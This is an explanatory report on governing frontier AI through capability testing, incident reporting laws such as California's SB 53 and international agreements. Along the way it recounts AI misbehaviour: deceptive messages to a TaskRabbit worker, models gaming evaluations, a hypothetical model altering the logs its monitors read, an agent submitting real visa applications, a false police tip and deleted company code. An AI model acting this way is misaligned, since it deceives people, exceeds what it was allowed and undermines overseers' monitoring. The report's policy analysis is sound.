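# Governing frontier AI by continuous testing, incident reporting and international coordination, and why timing matters

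## What the three tools are and where they came from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan a task, operate other software and work through many steps with little human supervision. Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have proposed three main tools for governing frontier AI. The first is to test what a model can do, both before and after its release. The second is for developers to report to an authority when something goes wrong. The third is for countries to coordinate by agreeing on shared tests, definitions and limits.

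What counts as frontier AI changes as the technology advances. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average ability of the best existing models and that also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition is there because researchers understand new kinds of models less well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed amount of computing power, but it includes agents, groups of agents and robots. An agent with permission to run code can cause harm directly, while a model that only answers questions causes harm through the people who read its answers. The danger an agent poses therefore depends partly on the tools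 and permissions that people give it.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. The usual example is biological weapons, where a developer wants to know whether its model would help a person with ordinary scientific training make a known pathogen. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes how the developer Anthropic examined its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, had it attempt parts of the process of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. Each task stands in for one step towards a weapon, which nobody actually makes, so the testers must judge from the separate results whether the whole process has become easier.

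A test result is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't, because a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance.

Shevlane and colleagues also distinguished what a model can do from what it tends to do, and proposed "alignment evaluations" to measure the latter. They expected these to be harder to build, since a model would have to behave well across a very wide range of situations, including ones where it has a real opportunity to misbehave. Their working rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued harmful aims of its own.

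Developers use capability thresholds to turn test scores into decisions. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must take a stated action. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, has two such levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and safeguards must then be in place even during development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, explains in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that capability became the usual yardstick in biosafety because it tracks risk better than the amount of computing power used in training does, and is easier to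 measure than risk itself.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to what it finds. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The contents vary. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025, nine set capability thresholds and eight stated conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

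The timing of a test depends on what counts as deployment. External deployment makes a model available to customers or the public. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without public release. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model used internally to help engineers write code could insert subtle vulnerabilities into it. A rule that takes effect only at public release does not cover internal deployment.

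Users find new applications for a model after its release, and developers update it, so the proposal is for continuous evaluation, meaning tests repeated throughout a model's life, on a schedule or at set triggers. Such a schedule can be hard to keep, even for a company that wants one. Anthropic (2026) reports in a history of its policy that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

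### Incident reports

An incident report is a notice to an authority that an AI system has caused harm or come close to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites recent cases, including one in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. A useful report of such an event would state which model was involved, what permissions it had, what it did and what the company lost.

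If an access control had blocked the deletion at the last moment, it would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The system would still have had the same fault, and people could have learned the same lesson from it.

Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. Wei and Heim count it as one. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. Legislators have added other terms, including "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act and "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. A company that operates in several places may therefore have to report an event to one authority but not to another.

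People also disagree about how much the law should require. A company can interpret a voluntary commitment for itself and withdraw it, whereas a state can enforce a legal duty and punish failure. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum favours formal reports for precisely defined events and voluntary channels for near misses, arguing that a broad duty would bury important signals and discourage early warnings. Its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine other industries, nevertheless found a real tension between learning from mistakes and punishing them, because the prospect of fines can deter people from coming forward. Few systems manage both, and Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate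 system for each.

### Agreements between countries

The *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the best-known agreement between countries on frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined it at a summit the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and singled out those in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop risk-based policies at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ.

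Under the declaration, no government took on a duty that another could enforce. A stronger agreement might forbid the release of any model above a stated threshold. It would then need verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping a commitment, which the declaration does not provide. The declaration did help to produce a shared body of evidence, the International AI Safety Report series. An independent team writes the reports with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

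### How the tools are meant to work together

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model's ability to break into computer systems, finds it below the threshold, and releases the model. A customer then connects the model to software tools the testers never tried, and the resulting agent enters a network without permission. The developer reports the incident, writes a new test that includes those tools, runs it on the released model, and restricts or withdraws the model if it fails. The authority that received the report warns other developers, whose models may have the same ability. If the authority has an agreement with foreign governments, their testers can run the new test too.

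Shevlane and colleagues had already outlined the domestic half of this loop. Developers would watch how people used a released model, design new tests around whatever surprised them, and use the findings in training later models. Reports are needed because testing before release cannot catch everything and may be catching less than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

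International coordination of testing and incident reporting is still mostly a plan. The World Internet Conference wants countries to produce test results that others can compare and review, check one another's safety commitments, and share incident reports so that they can protect people from problems found elsewhere. Its review of how well 24 countries had prepared, based on public information up to August 2026, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Most governments would therefore have little to share even if an agreement required it.

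### From research proposals to law

"Model evaluation for extreme risks", by Shevlane and colleagues, appeared in May 2023, with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits. The extreme risks it describes include those that could cause tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few existing tests looked for risks on that scale. In one early effort, ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves, before either model's wider release. During the GPT-4 test, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs.

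A test of this kind does not determine what a developer should do about a bad result. ARC Evals proposed that companies decide this beforehand, in what it called a responsible scaling policy. The developer would name the abilities it could not yet handle safely, test for them, and pause if its protections were not keeping up with those abilities. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was its commitment to pause training or delay release.

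METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued for the idea a week later, saying that people who feared catastrophe and people who thought that fear premature could both accept such a policy, because it would halt development only where tests found danger. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short and did not intend them to replace regulation. It also recognized that cautious companies might slow down while others rushed ahead.

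Governments took up testing at Bletchley. Alongside the declaration, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies endorsed tests before and after deployment, and the governments in the group planned to share results where they safely could. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group, which did not include China. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to carry out such tests. But according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had promised the institute pre-release access had not yet provided it.

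The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific company promises so far. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the AGORA database of AI policy documents reproduces, sixteen companies voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

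At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to evade human oversight or to help terrorists acquire biological weapons. China took part in the discussions but is not listed as a signatory in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

By December 2025 twelve companhad published frameworks. The weakness METR had foreseen appeared in the oldest of them in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while competitors did not, less responsible developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, accept that this problem is real, but think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also note that the company kept its existing protections and promised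 regular risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally.

Meanwhile, lawmakers were writing parts of the company frameworks into law. When Wei and Heim surveyed the field in July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, and China's concerned "illegal content" rather than dangerous abilities. California and New York have since enacted laws on frontier AI. Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's rules. Even so, Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary.

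People hold five different views on what should come next. Some would start with disclosure, requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents. Others would make regular testing the core duty, and still others would require government approval before any frontier model is released. Advocates of international coordination doubt that any country can manage the risks alone, while opponents of new rules fear that governments will adopt bad ones that are hard to change. They disagree on four questions: whether capability tests can give governments the information they need, whether reporting rules reveal serious incidents, how much depends on acting early while the evidence is still weak, and whether rival states can cooperate.

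## The case for disclosure first

Supporters of disclosure first want governments to make developers publish how they handle dangerous capabilities and report what goes wrong. Legislators would then use what they learned to write stricter rules. California built a law on this idea in 2025, and New York and Illinois have adopted close versions of it. Two reports by overlapping groups of researchers make the case most fully. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, sets out the principles. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, advises the state on putting the law into practice.

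Some of these researchers know the law closely but can't judge it as outsiders, because they now have a stake in the result. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write the Carnegie one, works at Anthropic. Michael Chen, who also helped write the Carnegie report, has joined the state office that receives incident reports.

### Why start with disclosure

Newsom commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill. The California Report took no position on any particular bill. Its starting point was that outsiders knew little about the data developers used, their safety practices, their tests before release or the effects of their models afterwards. To restrict a dangerous capability, a legislature has to choose a threshold, a test and a remedy, and the companies hold most of the facts it needs to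 make those choices.

The Carnegie report describes an evidence dilemma, a choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. A premature rule can stay in force long after it has proved useless, while a late one leaves people unprotected until it takes effect. Disclosure is attractive because it is useful whatever the evidence turns out to show. If the reports describe little danger, the companies have lost some staff time, but if they describe a lot, legislators can write a rule for failures that have actually happened.

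Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harm that has already occurred, so their argument does not require waiting until people get hurt. They also argue from the early history of the internet that a policy's first design choices constrain later ones, which is a reason to begin soon, but with something legislators can revise. On thresholds, for example, they want a way to replace the metric as well as the cutoff value.

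Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Developers, who have most of the technical expertise, choose their own safeguards and publish the evidence for them. The government checks those claims using outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and reports of what happens after release. Bommasani and colleagues add that once a problem is reported, an existing regulator may already have the power to deal with it, in which case no new AI law is needed.

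Even people who are usually wary of regulation support disclosure first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

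One reason for the broad support is that the duties are familiar and therefore easy to accept. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, much of the Californian law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. The law also helps the more careful companies, since a developer that publishes unflattering test results no longer has to compete with one that publishes nothing.

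### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

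A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds, its use of outside testers and the risks of internal deployment. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

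These provisions give legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but companies still write the promises themselves. SB 53 also lets a company withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, as long as the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, large or not. It applies to a critical safety incident, which the law defines by four triggers:

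1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if someone dies or suffers injury as a result. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and exfiltration means copying them out of the developer's systems. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If the theft injures nobody, this trigger does not apply.
2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person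 did it.
3. "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." One injured person is enough. The law does not define loss of control.
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". Nobody has to get hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it must happen outside a test designed to elicit it.

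The exception for tests protects a useful practice. Developers deliberately give models opportunities to deceive them, because it is better to find the fault in a laboratory than in use. If developers had to report every such finding, they would have a reason to test less. But the exception is narrow. It would not cover a model that disabled its own monitoring during an ordinary test of its coding ability, because nobody had designed that test to elicit deception.

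The other three triggers require actual harm, so most near misses fall outside the duty. Legislators chose this limit through amendments that, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

Suppose that on 1 March an engineer discovers that a model writing code inside the company has altered the logs its monitors rely on, hiding some of its actions. Nobody is hurt, so only the deception trigger could apply, and the developer must judge whether the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If so, it has 15 days, until 16 March, to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Had the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. If the developer decides that the deception trigger does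 not apply, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that it made this decision.

Employees can help correct a bad decision by reporting it. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who manage these risks for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

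The report can be short. The law requires the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. It does not require the developer to explain which permissions the model had or why the safeguards failed, although another developer would need those details to avoid the same fault. The office could request further details, and the developer may file an amended report if it learns more.

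The office must review each developer's report. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, it may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025), a news outlet, notes that even lawmakers' copies may be redacted.

From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents, without names. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". These documents are the main formal way for California to use what it learns from disclosures to improve legislation.

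### How the other laws differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. According to *The new frontier*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, New York's approach had differed markedly from California's until the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought it into line. Illinois followed with its own law in July. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common model for the three states, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

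The EU developed its rules separately. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

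| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | As in California | As in California |
| What counts | Listed harms to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Four triggers, three of which require harm | Closely follows California | The same four triggers |
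| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
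| When the clock starts | When the developer learns of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | When it has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Duty in force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as its length. Under the amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate publishes it, the 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay a report by prolonging its investigation. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when suspicion became discovery.

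The deadlines also suit different purposes. A report within 72 hours can help officials contain an incident that is still under way, but the developer may not yet know what caused it. The Code of Practice therefore calls for several reports. The first can be brief. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any related pattern they have noticed, such as a run of near misses. For learning from failures, this report is much better than the one California requires.

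The American laws cover cases where a model deceives its own developer but has not yet harmed anyone. The EU's definition of a serious incident does not list such cases, but it is wider in other respects. It includes violations of fundamental rights, and a single case of serious harm to someone's health can be enough.

Illinois has gone furthest of the three states towards verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its disclosure duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

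Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's summary, calls the Illinois audit mandate the first of its kind in the country. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and made the required disclosures. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough.

New York can also adapt more quickly than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update SB 53's definitions, while New York's RAISE Act lets a regulator make rules. If the first reports reveal a gap, New York may be able to close some of it without a new statute.

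All three states let developers meet certain duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard instead, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In Illinois, that standard must include independent audits. There is no federal statute for companies to follow yet.

### The federal position

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), looks at which existing federal and state laws might apply. A listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. All 50 states require companies to notify people of certain leaks of personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products. Each of these laws covers a particular kind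 of harm, so a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or customer was harmed.

The White House acted on incident reporting in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department without being asked to. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts the case. Testers had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted the applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

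A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Days later it asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. No statute accompanied the demand, so it lacks the defined triggers, deadlines and fines of the state laws.

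The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced agents. Their central term is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The term excludes cases where an attacker has tricked the agent into misbehaving, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page.

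The visa applications fit this definition well, as Hoefer points out. They would probably not have qualified in California, because nobody was injured and nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the model deceived Anthropic to escape its monitoring. The agencies also define near misses and provide channels for sharing them. In their guidance, they ask developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. In theory, the government would learn much more from this than from a Californian report, but companies can ignore the guidance.

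A reporting deadline helps only after someone notices the incident. In another case that Hoefer describes, a model under test at Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule would not have shortened the first two months of that delay. A reporting duty therefore depends on monitoring inside the company, and the state laws leave most of the details of that monitoring to the developer's own framework.

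In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would extend the three states' approach to the whole country, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the draft would combine disclosure and incident reporting with audits of developers by independent companies, supervised by a federal AI centre.

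*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from July 2026, warned that the then-current draft of a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. If a court then struck down the federal duties, companies might be left with no such rules. A revised version would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

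### Whether disclosure changes anything

Critics reply that a government can read an incident report and still be unable to act on it. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it on, but the law gives it no power to order a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. The EU has kept such powers alongside its reporting duty. A disclosure law may even do some harm if it makes the public think somebody is in control.

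The disclosures may also be unreliable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group quotes Newsom himself as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough."

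The penalties are weak as well. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only the large ones. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, according to bill text from the New York State Senate. Under the EU's AI Act, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

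Supporters of disclosure can answer that companies may report more frankly to an office with no power to shut down a model, because fear of punishment discourages candour. The argument is strongest for near misses, which outsiders may never discover, and weaker for deaths and large losses, which are likely to come to light anyway.

Their main reply is that disclosure was only meant to be the first stage. The Carnegie report says that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". It recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

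States have gone further. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53's passage. In November 2026, Newsom proposed giving California emergency authority to shut down AI systems. He also proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

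The prediction that disclosure would become an excuse to do nothing more has not come true in California. How much the mandatory reports contributed is less clear. Newsom made his proposal six weeks before the first yearly summary was due, although the office could have shown him individual reports earlier. The visa applications and the false police tip became public because Anthropic disclosed them. Publicity about incidents may have influenced policy more than the formal process did, and that publicity depended largely on a company's willingness to disclose incidents that embarrassed it.

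Most supporters and critics therefore agree that governments will need more than disclosure, but they disagree about whether to wait for the reports before adding stronger powers. Waiting makes sense if early incidents are small, frequent and visible enough for legislators to learn from before a large one happens. California's reporting triggers are poorly suited to this approach because they leave out most small incidents.

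## The case for testing on a regular schedule

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. People who favour regular testing want to find dangerous abilities earlier, by running tests and publishing risk reports on a fixed schedule instead of around product launches. Developers usually test a model shortly before release and describe the results in a system card published with the model. California's SB 53 likewise requires large developers to publish their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The only risk report it requires at regular intervals is a quarterly summary about internal use, which covers only whatever assessments the developer has made.

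### The trouble with launch day

Rules that take effect at launch are easy to adopt because companies already test models and write system cards then. Supporters of a regular schedule accept this, and some expect most new duties to apply at launch anyway, but they worry about the quality of work done then. Launches are complicated and usually rushed. If a model can't be released until a test is done, managers will press for the test to finish on time. Attempts to bring out a model's full abilities with different prompts and tools are easy to cut when time is short. The rush also takes safety researchers away from other work.

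A test before release may come too late, because the developer has usually been using the model internally for a while by then. Someone could already have stolen the weights, and the model could already have tampered with the company's code or with the training of its successor. Supporters of scheduled testing think that most of the risk probably arises during internal use. They also think that a rule tied to release implies that everything before release is safe, and that even people who know better may come to plan their work around the release date.

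Some models never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had built Model 2, which is more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 and which it has no plans to release (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). A testing duty that begins at release would never apply to such a model, and it might even give companies a reason to keep their best models private to avoid the test.

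Companies could instead report every quarter. Each report would cover released models, plus any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than those and that the company has used for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, the requirement could apply only above a minimum level of capability. Companies could also wait a few months before disclosing details, as long as progress is not much faster than in 2025.

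### What should set off a new test

Developers and regulators have used four triggers for a new evaluation, usually in combination: a public release, growth in training compute, elapsed time and a jump in capability.

Public release is the easiest trigger for testing to check, because everyone can see it happen. It also gives the developer a strong reason to finish the test, since the developer earns no revenue from the model until then. But a release trigger doesn't cover internal use, or later changes to the model unless each update counts as a new release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models the company plans to release, and also significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. The release trigger still has influential supporters, including Microsoft, whose *AI Safety Can’t Wait* called in December 2026 for mandatory government testing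 of the most advanced models before release.

Growth in training compute can trigger a test much earlier, partway through training, before anyone has used the model. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for one after every sixfold increase. A rule that counts only raw computing power misses a model that improved because of better data or training methods. Counting effective compute solves part of this problem, but it relies on the developer's own estimate of how much its algorithms have improved, which outsiders can hardly check.

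Testing at fixed intervals catches gradual changes, such as a series of small updates or a new way of connecting an old model to software tools. It also applies to models that nobody outside the company has heard of. However, a much stronger model may appear the day after a test and run untested until the next one. If nothing has changed since the last test, the developer repeats the work for little benefit.

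A jump in capability is closest to what regulators care about, but someone has to measure capability to notice the jump, and whether they notice it can depend on the measure they choose. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's August disclosures, gives two results for Model 2. On an index of general capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi put at about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Model 2 might have needed a full evaluation at once under a rule based on the research test, but none under a rule based on the index.

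The EU's Code of Practice draws on all four triggers. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. During development they run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or stage of development. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office if something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training that changes what the model can do. For their most capable models on the market, they must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or they will release a more capable one within a month. This six-month update is the closest the EU's rules come to a regular schedule, but it does not cover a model that a company keeps internal, even if that model is the company's best.

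### One model under four rules

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in December and starts using it to write code inside the company on 12 January. The developer completes its tests for dangerous capabilities on 20 March and releases the model on 14 April. The company will have used the model for 67 days before anyone knows the test results.

| Trigger | When the test is due | Is the March test in time? | If the developer cancels the release |
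|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Before 14 April | Yes, by 25 days | No test is due |
| Fourfold growth in training compute | In December, when training passes that mark | No, it is about three months late | The test is still due |
| Elapsed time, at the end of each quarter | 31 March | Yes, by 11 days | The test is still due |
| Capability jump, within 30 days of the developer noticing it | 11 February, if quick tests reveal the jump on 12 January | No, it is 37 days late | The test is still due |

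These results depend on the details. If the developer used only twice as much compute as for its last tested model and got the rest of the improvement from better methods, the compute trigger would never apply. If it ran no quick tests in January, it would not notice the jump until March, and the March test would count as prompt. How soon a scheduled test covers the model also depends partly on luck. If the quarterly test had fallen on 10 January, the model would have missed it by two days, and the next test would have been due on 10 April, after 88 days of internal use.

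A simpler rule would require a test before any internal use. Supporters of a regular schedule mostly oppose this, at least while progress is no faster than it was in 2025. The pressure to hurry would move to an earlier date and probably get worse. Developers also train and use models in increasingly complicated ways, so it is hard to say when internal use begins. And companies would fight having to disclose unannounced models. Some companies do check models voluntarily before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the company's review process before internal deployment.

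### Anthropic's reporting calendar

Anthropic has gone furthest towards a regular schedule in its own rules. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, separately from its system cards. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication and covers every model publicly available on that date. It also covers any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because the model might act against its developers' intentions or because it might automate research. At a minimum, that includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

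Between scheduled reports, Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. Because the comparison is with models it has already analysed, a series of small improvements can add up to a significant one. In its next scheduled report, Anthropic must then state whether any decision to start using such a model internally still seems reasonable.

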